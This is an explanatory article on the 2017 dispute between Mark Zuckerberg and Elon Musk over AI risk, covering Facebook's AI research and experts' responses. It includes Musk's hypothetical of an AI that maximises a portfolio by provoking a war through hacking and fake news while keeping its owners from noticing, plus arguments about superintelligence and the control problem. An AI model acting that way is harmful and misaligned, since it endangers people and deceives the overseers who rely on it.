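# Mark Zuckerberg's July 2017 remark that AI doomsday talk is "pretty irresponsible"

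## The backyard broadcast and Facebook's AI research in 2017

On 23 July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Facebook, used a live video to criticise people who predict that artificial intelligence will end in catastrophe. He called such talk negative and, "in some ways", "pretty irresponsible". He was answering a viewer's question about Elon Musk, the chief executive of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Eight days earlier Musk had told a meeting of US state governors that AI put civilisation at risk. Musk soon criticised Zuckerberg in turn on Twitter, and newspapers reported the exchange as a public quarrel between two billionaires.

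Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as labelling photographs or steering a car, and every AI product on sale in 2017 was narrow. General AI, which nobody had built, would be able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that a person can. A superintelligence would be better than people at nearly all of them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. Most AI leaders at the time thought human-level machines were several decades away, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI*, and some doubted that they would ever arrive. Many experts also believed that a machine that reached human level would quickly become superintelligent.

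### What Zuckerberg said

Zuckerberg spent that Sunday afternoon slow-cooking a brisket in his backyard in Palo Alto, California, and he put the video on Facebook under the caption "Live grilling in my backyard". In the nearly 90-minute video, he gave tips on cooking ribs and talked about his personal challenge for the year. *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg says Elon Musk’s AI ‘doomsday’ predictions* (Shankar, 2017) reported that around the 50-minute mark he came to a question from a viewer who had watched a recent interview with Musk. The viewer wrote that Musk's largest fear for the future was AI, and asked what Zuckerberg thought of AI and how it could affect the world.

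The wording of his reply comes from reporters. *Zuckerberg Videos*, a list in the Zuckerberg Files, a Marquette University archive of his public statements, has no entry between 12 July and 6 September 2017. The fullest text is in International Business Times UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'*, though it lacks one sentence that other outlets printed. The versions differ in small ways that don't change the sense of the answer. Fox News, in a report from the magazine PCMag, quotes the viewer as asking how AI could affect "networks in a 'deep' way". Some reporters quote Zuckerberg as saying "I am optimistic", and others "I'm really optimistic".

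Zuckerberg began by saying that he was generally an optimistic person, that people can build things and make the world better, and that he was especially optimistic about AI. He said he did not understand the "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and added, "It's really negative and in some ways I actually think it is pretty irresponsible." Axios and Shankar both quote a forecast, missing from the fullest text of his remarks, that within "five to 10 years" AI would bring a great many improvements to the quality of people's lives.

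Zuckerberg said AI was already helping to diagnose diseases and match drugs to patients based on their illnesses, and that it would bring good care to people who would otherwise have gone without. He said car accidents were still among the leading causes of death, so eliminating them with AI would be a dramatic improvement.

He then conceded, in response to claims that AI will hurt people, that technology can generally be used for good and bad, and that its makers need to be careful about what they build, how they build it and how people will use it. But he found the case for slowing down AI development "really questionable". He said that anyone who argues against AI is arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis for the sick, and that he did not see "how in good conscience some people can do that". He finished by saying that he was probably more optimistic than a lot of people.

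Much of the later argument was about what people took Zuckerberg to mean. He did not name Musk in his answer, as Fortune (2017) pointed out, although the viewer's question did. Headline writers added the name, and Lui (2017), *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, is typical. Their reading was still natural, because Zuckerberg read the question aloud before answering it, as Clifford reports in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, and so knew whose fear he was dismissing. He softened the charge of irresponsibility with the words "in some ways", which most headlines dropped.

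He also did not say which predictions he had in mind. "Doomsday scenarios" could cover human extinction, a war that a machine provokes, or killer robots in the street. In the published versions, he never mentions general AI or superintelligence. He does not claim that a catastrophe is impossible or put a probability on one. Calling people irresponsible for spreading a prediction leaves open whether the prediction is true. He said nothing about government regulation, which Musk had asked for. The nearest he came was his remark about slowing down.

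### What Musk had told the governors

Musk had spoken on Saturday 15 July in Providence, Rhode Island, at a meeting of the National Governors Association. (The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* mistakenly dates the speech to June, but Morris (2017) covered it the same day in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*.) Musk took questions from Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, so this was probably the "interview" that Zuckerberg's viewer had watched. AI took up only a small part of the hour, which also covered driverless cars and space travel.

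Musk's central claim was that AI "is a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He said car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food were different because they hurt some people without destroying society. According to Inverse's report of the speech, he said that regulation normally comes only after a lot of bad things happen and the public protests, and that a government then takes many years to set up an agency over the companies' objections. Society can survive that delay when the harm is a dangerous drug, but there may be no second chance if the harm is to civilisation as a whole, so Musk wanted rules in place before any such harm occurred.

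Musk also made an economic argument. If a company paused to check whether its AI was safe, he argued, its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster. No company could therefore pause alone, and a regulator would have to impose the pause on "all the teams in the game", as Morris quotes him. The companies could carry on once the regulator was satisfied. Musk added that he was against overregulation. When John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, asked what political leaders should do, Musk said they should start by learning as much as they could.

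Musk said robots would take over jobs and eventually "do everything, bar nothing". He feared that people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street. He worried more about software spread through computer networks, which could start a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and false press releases. He imagined an AI that held investments in the defence industry and used hacking and disinformation to set off a conflict that would raise their value. As evidence, he cited his own access to the most advanced systems, which the governors could not verify, and the progress of Google DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten the best human player of the board game. That program was also narrow AI. It showed that progress could be fast, but did little to show that a system of the kind Musk feared was close.

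### Facebook's research laboratory

Zuckerberg ran one of the companies that Musk wanted the government to regulate, and by 2017 it had a serious research operation. Facebook founded Facebook AI Research (FAIR) at the end of 2013. *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) reproduces the announcement by the lab's director, Yann LeCun, who set it the "ambitious, long-term goal" of major advances in AI and kept a part-time professorship at New York University. LeCun was a leading figure in deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

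The laboratory grew quickly. Columbia University's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* describes an early stage with about 20 people in New York, a similar number in Menlo Park, California, and about five in a new Paris office. In September 2017, LeCun told reporters that he had about 105 researchers and software engineers, spread roughly equally over the three sites (Vanian, 2017, *Facebook's Artificial Intelligence Is Spreading to This City*). A fourth laboratory was about to open in Montreal.

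FAIR worked much like a university department, publishing its papers early and giving away much of its code. Facebook lists some of the results in a history of the laboratory's first five years. In 2014 FAIR researchers built a network with a memory, which could read a short summary of *The Lord of the Rings* and then answer questions about where Frodo and the ring had ended up. In 2016 they built fastText, a tool that sorts text into categories and cut some training runs from days to seconds. At the start of 2017 they announced PyTorch, a free software kit for building neural networks, which many outside researchers adopted. In the same history, Facebook describes FAIR's purpose as understanding the nature of intelligence in order to create intelligent machines, though each system the laboratory produced was narrow.

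Fortune reported that two days after the broadcast, Zuckerberg mentioned a new Facebook AI research paper. The paper, *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2017), introduced an image-recognition design called DenseNet and won a best-paper award at a leading computer vision conference.

A convolutional network identifies what is in a picture by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer scans its input for patterns and produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers marking where each pattern occurs. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine these into wheels or faces. In the plain design, a layer receives only the maps from the layer directly before it, so a detail found by layer two reaches layer twenty only if every layer in between passes it on. Training sends corrections for the network's errors back from the last layer towards the first, and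 these tend to shrink on the way until the early layers hardly learn, which engineers call the vanishing-gradient problem.

DenseNet shortens the route by feeding the maps of each layer to every later layer. The number of connections is easy to work out. Layer one receives only the picture, which makes one connection. Layer two receives the picture and the maps of layer one, which makes two, and so on up to the last layer, number L, which has L connections coming in. The total is

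1 + 2 + 3 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2.

A network of five layers therefore has 15 connections, where a plain chain has five. With 100 layers the figures are 5,050 and 100.

The extra wiring makes the network smaller. Each layer can draw directly on everything the earlier layers have found, so it does not need to find it again and can add just a few maps of its own. The whole network then needs far fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The researchers tried DenseNet on four standard recognition tests, three with photographs to sort into categories and one with house numbers to read. On most of them it clearly beat the best earlier results while using less computation.

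DenseNet was excellent engineering, and it was narrow AI. A DenseNet trained to sort photographs cannot plan a journey or hold a conversation, and nothing in the paper is relevant to whether a more general system would be safe.

### AI in Facebook's products

A separate group, Applied Machine Learning, turned research into features. *Inside Facebook's Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Facebook set up the group in September 2015 and that its head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, described it as the commercial arm of FAIR. It had about 100 people in the spring of 2016, twice as many as FAIR. In March 2017, Facebook (2017) described a training scheme that let engineers spend one or two years in FAIR and then take what they had learned to Applied Machine Learning or the News Feed.

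The group ran an internal platform, FBLearner Flow, which about 750 Facebook engineers were using by March 2016. Facebook did not release this one, saying it was useless without the company's data. The platform's models learned from the activity of 1.5 billion users and made about six million predictions a second, such as who was in a photograph or whether a message was spam. These predictions helped decide which posts appeared in a person's feed and which advertisements appeared beside them. Facebook's own translation models handled two billion feed items a day and had replaced a service from Microsoft. Other models described photographs aloud to blind users or mapped populations from satellite images to show where poorer countries lacked broadband.

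In Facebook's *Q1 FY2016 Earnings Call Transcript* (2016), from 27 April of that year, Zuckerberg tells investors that the company's biggest aim in AI is to build services with better perception than people have, meaning sight, hearing and language. He thought this was possible within five to ten years, the same span he would give in the backyard broadcast. BigDATAwire's *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says* (2016) put the date between 2021 and 2026. He added that this "doesn't mean that the computers will be thinking or be generally better". His main example was a modest one, choosing better posts to show users. Facebook ranked posts by crude signals, such as who a user's friends were, because its systems could not tell what a photograph showed or what an article was about.

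It would also sell more advertising, which brought in $5.2 billion of Facebook's $5.4 billion in revenue that quarter. Higginbotham explains that machine learning makes the site easier to use, so people stay longer and Facebook can show them more advertisements and target them better. Rules on privacy and facial recognition had already prevented Facebook from launching a feature in Europe that recognised the faces of users' friends in its photo-sharing app, Moments. Musk had proposed a regulator with the power to halt AI work across the industry, which could have hurt Facebook's business much more.

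Zuckerberg therefore had a commercial interest in AI having a good reputation, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but not to reject it. Musk had interests in AI too, since he had co-founded the AI research group OpenAI and Tesla used AI in its cars. Zuckerberg defended AI by pointing to medicine and safer cars, and did not mention Facebook's feeds or advertisements. Safer cars were closer to Musk's business than to his own. Medicine was a personal cause, since he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had created the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, whose aims included helping to cure all disease by the end of the century.

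## Zuckerberg's argument for optimism and the objections to it

Zuckerberg's backyard answer was short, but he had made most of its points at greater length during 2016. Together they make a fairly strong argument. He argued that dangerous AI is a long way off, that machines serve people unless their makers blunder badly, and that engineers can deal with safety problems as they come up, as they did with aircraft. He also argued that AI can save lives, so delaying it kills people. Zuckerberg never set the argument out in this order, and a reader can accept some of it and reject the rest.

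### A remote danger

On 3 January 2016 Zuckerberg announced that he would spend the year building "a simple AI" to run his home. *Mark Zuckerberg Is Making His Own Personal AI Helper* (Smith, 2016) quotes his replies to comments under the post. Zuckerberg wrote that some people "fear-monger" about AI as a huge danger, but that this seemed "far-fetched" to him and much less likely than disasters from widespread disease or violence. One follower asked him not to accidentally create Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, and he promised to be careful.

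Zuckerberg thought the danger remote because nobody knew how to build the kind of machine people feared. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016) quotes him as saying at a phone industry fair in February that year that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works". The AI of the day recognised patterns, as a driverless car did to stay in its lane.

Building the home assistant confirmed this view. Zuckerberg named it Jarvis, after the electronic butler in *Iron Man*, and described what it could do and where it fell short in *Mark Zuckerberg Introduces His Smart Butler, Jarvis, to the World* (December 2016). Jarvis controlled the lights, temperature, music and security. It also let in expected guests by detecting a face in the camera images, identifying the person, and checking for them on a list of visitors.

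Language was harder. Jarvis began by looking for keywords such as "bedroom", "lights" and "on", which worked for lamps but not for music. "Play someone like you" is a request for one song by Adele, "play someone like adele" for a similar artist, and "play some adele" for a playlist. A system can learn such differences from feedback on its mistakes, but what it learns doesn't carry over well to other settings. Speech software trained on people talking to a search engine does worse with people talking to each other. Zuckerberg concluded that AI systems were more specialised than they looked, and that general AI was therefore further off than it seemed.

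Zuckerberg wrote that everything he had built for Jarvis, his home assistant, was a variant of the same pattern recognition, and that nobody knew how to apply an idea from one field to a completely different one. *Here Are 3 Things Mark Zuckerberg Says He Learned About Artificial Intelligence* (Eadicicco, 2016) lists this continuing need for human guidance among his most significant lessons. Jarvis had taken him about 100 hours, and he doubted that 1,000 more would give him a system that could learn new skills on its own unless he made a fundamental breakthrough. He thought AI was close to driving cars and curing diseases, while researchers were still working out what real intelligence is.

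This is good evidence about the methods of 2016 but much weaker evidence about when general AI will arrive. Zuckerberg could see that his own tools would not produce it, but not how soon somebody would find better ones, and he allowed for that when he mentioned a breakthrough. He also compared AI with disease and violence only by how likely each disaster is. Epidemics and wars kill enormous numbers of people, but humanity has survived all of them so far. A less likely disaster that nobody survives could still deserve as much attention.

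Even if Zuckerberg was right that the danger was remote, it doesn't follow that preparation could wait, because that also depends on how long the preparation takes. If general AI is 40 years away, the research needed to make it safe can wait 30 years if it takes ten, but has to start now if it takes 40. In 2017 nobody knew how far away general AI was or how long the research would take.

Keiran Harris, an Australian writer, made a similar point about time in Quillette's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Importance of Taking AI Risks Seriously*. He wrote that people aren't relieved to hear that catastrophic climate change is 50 years off, and asked why the same delay should reassure them about AI. He took the case for expecting superintelligence at all from the neuroscientist Sam Harris. Its three premises are that intelligence is a product of information processing, that people will go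 on improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. None of these premises includes a date, so Zuckerberg could have accepted all three and still thought superintelligence was a century away.

The climate comparison is imperfect because people know which emissions cause warming and could cut them today, whereas AI researchers in 2017 had no comparable list of things to do. An optimist can fairly reply that early work on an unknown machine may prove useless. This is a reason to limit preparation, but it doesn't show that there should be none, and some of the early work would be finding out what to prepare for.

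### Machines that serve people by default

In late February 2016 Zuckerberg met Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer, in Berlin. *Welt am Sonntag* printed their conversation that Sunday, according to CNN Money's *Mark Zuckerberg is 'very concerned' about ISIS threats* (2016). Zuckerberg told Döpfner that by default all the machines people build serve humans, and that this should remain so "unless we really mess something up". Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that he found Musk's reaction to AI somewhat hysterical. He thought machines would overtake people only if people programmed them to, just as computers won at chess because their designers had built them for it.

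Much of this argument is sound. A chess program will not develop political goals, however well it plays. Many popular fears about AI depend on the assumption that a clever enough machine will develop ambitions of its own, and Zuckerberg was right to ask where those ambitions would come from.

Musk, however, did not assume this. In a clip from Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*, which Fortune (2016) published that August, he says he worries less about an AI with "a will of its own" than about one that follows the will of the people who set its utility function. This is the formula a machine uses to score possible outcomes so that it can pick the best one. A formula could have a very bad result even if the people who wrote it meant well.

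Musk's example was an investment fund whose owners tell an AI to maximise the value of their portfolio. The AI bets that shares in consumer companies will fall, buys shares in defence companies, and then starts a war. The war ruins the consumer companies and enriches the defence companies, so the AI profits on both bets. The AI never disobeys. Its owners forgot to say that they didn't want a war, because no human trader would need to be told. Vanian (2017) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* that Musk gave the governors a similar example in July 2017.

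Zuckerberg had met a harmless version of the problem at home. He wrote that if he asked Jarvis for a song without naming a room, it might blast the music into his baby daughter's bedroom when she needed a nap. Jarvis would have carried out a reasonable request, but without context that any person in the house would have had.

His remark about chess computers also fits poorly with the methods his company was using. In deep learning, engineers choose the examples and the measure of success, and training produces behaviour that scores well. The engineers don't write that behaviour and may not foresee it, so a machine could do something harmful without anyone having programmed it to.

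A superintelligence also wouldn't need to be hostile to harm people. In Quillette, Harris compared it to a person who swats a mosquito at dinner. The person doesn't hate mosquitoes but gives their interests no weight, and Harris worried that a superintelligence might treat people's interests the same way.

None of this shows that such a disaster is likely. Musk's trading AI would have to understand politics well enough to start a war, forge convincing evidence, and keep its owners from noticing until it was too late. Nobody in 2017 had a system remotely like that, and a company that did might well test it before giving it money. Zuckerberg had also allowed for mistakes, so he and Musk disagreed mainly about how large a mistake would lead to disaster. Zuckerberg thought people would really have to mess something up, while Musk thought it could be enough to leave something out of an instruction,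 which people do every day. Musk's worry becomes more serious as machines become more capable, because they have more ways to raise their scores, including ways their owners never thought to forbid.

"Serve humans" is also vague about which humans. Harris speculated that even a perfectly safe machine that did whatever its creators asked could provoke an attack. If the Russian government suspected that Google was about to build one, he argued, it might attack Silicon Valley first to prevent an American company from gaining control of the world.

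### Planes first, flight safety afterwards

Zuckerberg's answer to worries about mistakes was that people would learn to make AI safe along the way. In the same interview he compared the debate to worrying in the 1800s that planes might one day exist and crash. People developed planes anyway and "then took care of flight safety". If they had put safety first, he said, nobody would ever have built one.

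The analogy is better than his critics tended to admit. A committee on air safety in 1850 could not have known about metal fatigue or crowded airports. Engineers learned about these problems once aircraft were flying, often from crashes.

But people can learn from a disaster only if some of them survive it. After a fatal plane crash, investigators study the wreckage, the manufacturer changes the design, and everyone else flies more safely. If the first serious failure of an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to investigate. Musk drew this distinction in his speech to the governors, citing plane crashes as an example of harm that society can absorb.

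He also used aviation to defend regulation. In the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he asks whether the average person would want to get rid of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, and trust manufacturers not to cut corners when profits were down, and answers, "Hell no." The example is a little awkward for him because Congress created the FAA in 1958 after a series of mid-air collisions, and he had said that this kind of slow, reactive regulation would come too late for AI.

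Zuckerberg's claim that putting safety first would have prevented flight is the weaker half of the analogy. Making a plane less likely to crash is part of building a plane. People can also check for one catastrophic outcome without abandoning the project. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it could not, and the test went ahead.

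The best defence of the analogy is that early AI failures will be small. The makers of a weak system can correct its mistakes and learn from them before they build a stronger one. This works if strong systems fail in the same ways as weak ones, and if there is enough time between them. Harris doubted that there would be time. He wrote that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine as intelligent as a very clever person could do 20,000 years of human-level work in a week. His arithmetic is about right, since a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years. But much research depends on experiments, and thinking faster does not make a cell divide faster or a factory go up sooner. The aeroplane analogy depends heavily on how quickly a machine could pass from human level to far beyond it, which the evidence in 2017 did not settle.

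### Lives lost to delay

Zuckerberg's moral argument also predates the broadcast. In August 2016, Fortune (2016) listed AI among Facebook's three areas of focus and quoted him as saying that it would "save lives". In the broadcast he went further and questioned the conscience of people who argue against AI. If driverless cars would end road deaths from the day they arrive, each year of delay means another year of road deaths. People tend to notice the deaths a new technology causes and overlook those it could have prevented, so Zuckerberg was right to count both.

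Musk had used the same argument a year earlier, when some people wanted Tesla to switch off Autopilot, a system that did part of the driving in its cars. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) replied that Autopilot, used correctly, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" out of fear of bad press or lawsuits.

Musk's evidence was thin. He cited an American average of one death for every 89 million miles driven and said that Autopilot would soon have covered twice that distance. At the average rate, about two deaths would occur over that distance, so one crash more or less could change the result substantially. He was more patient about full self-driving. He expected regulators to want about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved it worldwide, which would have taken more than five years at Tesla's rate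 of 3 million miles a day.

That October, Musk told reporters that writers are "killing people" if their negative articles dissuade anyone from using an autonomous vehicle, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk warns that people thinking negatively about self-driving cars could kill*. He complained that the press covered Autopilot crashes heavily but ignored the 1.2 million people who die each year in human-driven cars. Patrick George and Michael Ballaban of the car site Jalopnik called his attitude "an abdication of responsibility" and defended the right to question the technology. Their reply applies equally well to Zuckerberg's remark about Musk nine months later.

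Musk's two positions are compatible. He wanted driver assistance released quickly because he thought it saved lives, and he wanted advanced AI held back because he thought it could end civilisation. Similarly, a person can want both faster approval of new medicines and tight controls on research with dangerous viruses.

Zuckerberg's argument leaves no room for such a combination. In a few sentences he moved from people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" to people who want to slow AI down, and then to people "arguing against AI", as if they were all the same people. They hold three different positions:

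- **Opposing AI** means not wanting anyone to build it. This really would cost the world safer cars and better diagnosis, but it was not Musk's view. As Vanian notes, Tesla's self-driving cars could not improve without further advances in machine learning.
- **Slowing AI** costs lives only if the slowdown covers the systems that save them. Musk did ask the governors for a slowdown, but he did not say which systems he meant, so Zuckerberg had some reason to fear a brake on the whole industry.
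- **Warning about one kind of AI**, such as superintelligence, does not by itself delay a single car. It could do so indirectly, if it frightened the public or led to careless laws.

Zuckerberg's argument about lost lives is weakest when applied to the warnings themselves, which he called "irresponsible." To justify that charge, he would have to show that the warnings held up useful products and that they were false or exaggerated, because an accurate warning can be worth some delay. Less than two weeks after the broadcast, Korosec (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* that Musk had made a more modest proposal, for governments to study AI, which would not keep any cars off the road.

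Harris also objected to answering Musk with a list of benefits such as automated vehicles, which the founder of Tesla would already know about. Harris agreed that AI might become the best technological advance in human history, but he argued that its benefits do not remove an existential risk and have to be weighed against it.

A simple calculation, with invented assumptions and meant only as an illustration, shows how the weighing might go. Suppose that slowing AI by one year would cost 1.2 million lives, as many as die on all the world's roads in a year. This is generous to Zuckerberg, since it assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented every one of those deaths. Suppose also that the delay makes human extinction less likely by some probability p, and count only the 8 billion people now alive. The delay saves as many lives as it costs when

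p × 8,000,000,000 = 1,200,000,

which gives p = 0.00015, or 0.015 percentage points. That is about one chance in 6,700. If the year's delay reduces the risk of extinction by more than this, it saves more lives than it costs on average.

The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of road deaths, it falls to 0.0015 percentage points. If the delay also held back medicine and caused ten times as many deaths as the roads do, it rises to 0.15 percentage points. Counting future generations would make it far lower, because extinction would also prevent them from living.

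The small size of these numbers supports caution less than it seems to, because nobody in 2017 could measure a change of 0.015 percentage points in the risk of extinction, or even show that a delay would reduce the risk at all. If people may assume any tiny probability of saving the world, they can justify almost any sacrifice.

Zuckerberg's side can also answer that p could easily be zero, in which case 1.2 million people would die for nothing. If nobody understands intelligence well enough to know what would make it safe, researchers might learn nothing useful in the extra year. If American regulators paused American companies while laboratories elsewhere carried on, a less careful builder might produce the dangerous system on the same date, and the delay would have made the world less safe. Musk wanted the pause to apply to every competitor for much the same reason, but he was speaking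 to the governors of American states, who had no power over laboratories in other countries.

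## How Musk, AI researchers and the press responded

Musk replied early on Tuesday 25 July 2017, two days after the broadcast. A Twitter user had sent him a business newspaper's article about Zuckerberg's remark, and he answered, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." He had 10.6 million followers at the time, according to *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017). That day the news agency AFP wrote in *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) that the debate had "turned personal".

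SiliconANGLE (2017) pointed out that Musk did not explain how Zuckerberg's understanding was limited, or what the two men had said to each other. When another user asked him for a blog post with strong arguments that might win over sceptics, Musk replied, "Movie on the subject coming soon". The tweet therefore relied on Musk's own authority, and readers could not check it. Musk made almost the same charge against Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates in 2023, recalling early meetings with Gates, whose "understanding of A.I. was limited" (Fortune, 2023).

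### The dinner in Palo Alto

Musk and Zuckerberg had in fact discussed the dangers of AI at least once. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, reported that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his home on 19 November 2014. Musk had tweeted that August that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Zuckerberg thought he was being alarmist. Two researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives also attended. They failed to persuade Musk that he was wrong, and he told the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

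Yann LeCun, who ran the laboratory and was at the dinner, gave Metz that quotation. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail, so nobody outside the room knows which arguments Zuckerberg used or how well he understood Musk's, and the dinner isn't evidence that his understanding was limited. It does show that the disagreement was more than two years old and that Musk had heard Facebook's case from its best-qualified researcher. A few weeks after the dinner, Musk phoned LeCun and asked him to name top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

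Zuckerberg answered the tweet the same evening, without mentioning Musk, in a post the Marquette archive lists as *Zuckerberg Facebook post about Congrats to FB Team for Best Paper Award* (2017). The award was for DenseNet, an image-recognition design, and Zuckerberg added that deep learning could lead to breakthroughs in health care and self-driving cars. Vanian took the mention of the award as a hint to Musk that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited. If so, it was a weak reply, because the award showed that Zuckerberg employed excellent researchers, which Musk had not denied.

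### What AI researchers thought

Many researchers agreed with Zuckerberg, but several of the best-known statements on his side came before his broadcast, in response to Musk's speech to the governors. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, tweeted "One word: sigh" on 17 July, according to Big Think. He told Wired, in a remark that Vanian repeats, that he and others had tried without success to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI". Slashdot quotes his best-known line on the subject, that the problem is not that AI will get too smart and take over the world but that "it's too stupid and already has". He seems to have meant that people already rely on crude systems for decisions those systems make badly.

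Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, spoke at MIT the same day. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* quotes him as saying that people who give such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He said that people who do work in the field know how hard it is to get anything to work well enough to be a product.

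Brooks knew that difficulty well, and it is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence was close. But experts can misjudge the speed of their own field. In January 2016, DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, unveiled a program that had mastered Go, which top researchers had expected to take another decade. Metz reports that two weeks earlier, LeCun had said such a machine was unlikely to exist. Brooks was also wrong to suggest that only outsiders worried. The leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI believed that the self-learning methods behind the Go program could lead to superintelligence, and by 2018 both laboratories had AI safety research groups.

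He made a stronger case about regulation. AIwire's *Regulate AI?* quotes his argument that a new rule is pointless unless it changes something in the world. "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" he asked, and suggested starting with self-driving Teslas. Musk had no good answer, since he had admitted he wasn't sure what AI regulation would look like.

*Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017), published in the magazine Discover, included other experts' reasons for their views. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called Musk's fear a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. He wrote that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming", and proposed research on "AI guardians", systems that would monitor other AI systems and help keep them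 within the law. Martin Ford, who wrote a book on automation and unemployment, thought Musk's concern was legitimate but probably at least 30 to 50 years early. He opposed immediate restrictions because the United States was competing with China.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, had surveyed 300 leading researchers, most of whom expected it to take at least 50 more years to build machines as smart as humans. Walsh called Musk alarmist but agreed with him that governments should start regulating AI now, beginning with the "stupid AI" already in use, such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. He wasn't too worried about superintelligence because he expected safety researchers to work out the safeguards before it arrived. That depends on somebody doing the research, and people who share Musk's fear are among the most likely to fund it. In 2015, Musk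 gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies existential risks.

Etzioni went further in March 2018, at a private conference in Palm Springs organised by Amazon and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos. Brooks was debating the neuroscientist Sam Harris, whose argument for expecting superintelligence Quillette had used against Zuckerberg. Harris warned that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. Brooks replied, "This is something you have made up," and implied that nobody could prove the claim right or wrong. Etzioni then came up from the audience and criticised Harris for three minutes, saying that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the case for starting to worry was "very much a fringe argument".

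He offered no count, and the evidence is mixed. Walsh's survey supports him on timing. But in January 2017, at a meeting of AI researchers and others held by the Future of Life Institute in California, a moderator asked a panel of nine whether superintelligence was possible. Eight said yes, and Musk got a laugh by saying no. The institute had chosen the guests, and a person can think superintelligence is possible without worrying about it yet, but the idea was clearly not on the fringe.

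Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thought Musk's views were extreme and told Metz that Zuckerberg's were too. He agreed with Zuckerberg that the threat had not arrived, but he wanted researchers to use the "downtime, when things are calm" to prepare for the decades ahead. His position is more persuasive than Musk's or Zuckerberg's because it doesn't depend on knowing when the danger will come. Researchers can also prepare without delaying any products.

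### Where Bill Gates stood

Reporters often counted Gates as Musk's ally. Axios, in its report on Brooks, named him alongside Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking as a leading voice warning of a "dystopian, machine-led future". Gates got this reputation in 2015, when he wrote on Reddit that he agreed "with Elon Musk and some others" about superintelligence and didn't understand why some people weren't concerned, according to Trusted Reviews' *Bill Gates ‘concerned’ about artificial intelligence*.

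In September 2017 Bill Gates seemed to change sides. Futurism's *Everyone Has an Opinion* reported that he told WSJ. Magazine, in a joint interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI was "a case where Elon and I disagree". The fuller quotation in VentureBeat (2017) is more balanced. Gates said that the "control problem", the difficulty of keeping a very capable AI under human control, was not imminent and that people shouldn't panic about it, but that they also shouldn't "blithely ignore" the possibility that it would eventually emerge.

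Gates had probably changed his mind less than the headlines suggest. His 2015 remark had put the danger decades away. In another interview, reproduced in a forum post titled *Bill Gates*, he placed himself nearer to Musk's camp than to Google's but said he was "certainly not" among those who wanted to stop AI or slow it down. When Reddit users asked him about regulation in March 2016, he said he had not seen a concrete proposal, according to the World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016). He therefore agreed with Musk that the problem was real and with Zuckerberg that it was no reason to slow down, so a reporter could accurately quote him in support of either man.

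### Critics of both men

Some commentators thought both men were arguing about the wrong thing. A few hours after Musk's tweet, Andrew Ng, formerly chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said at an event in San Francisco that he saw no clear path to AI that surpassed human intelligence. He said society was "over-investing" attention in evil AI and giving too little to job losses and the changes to education they would require. He added that many people about to lose their jobs didn't know they were at risk. Zerega, the editor of VentureBeat, quoted the remarks and agreed with them.

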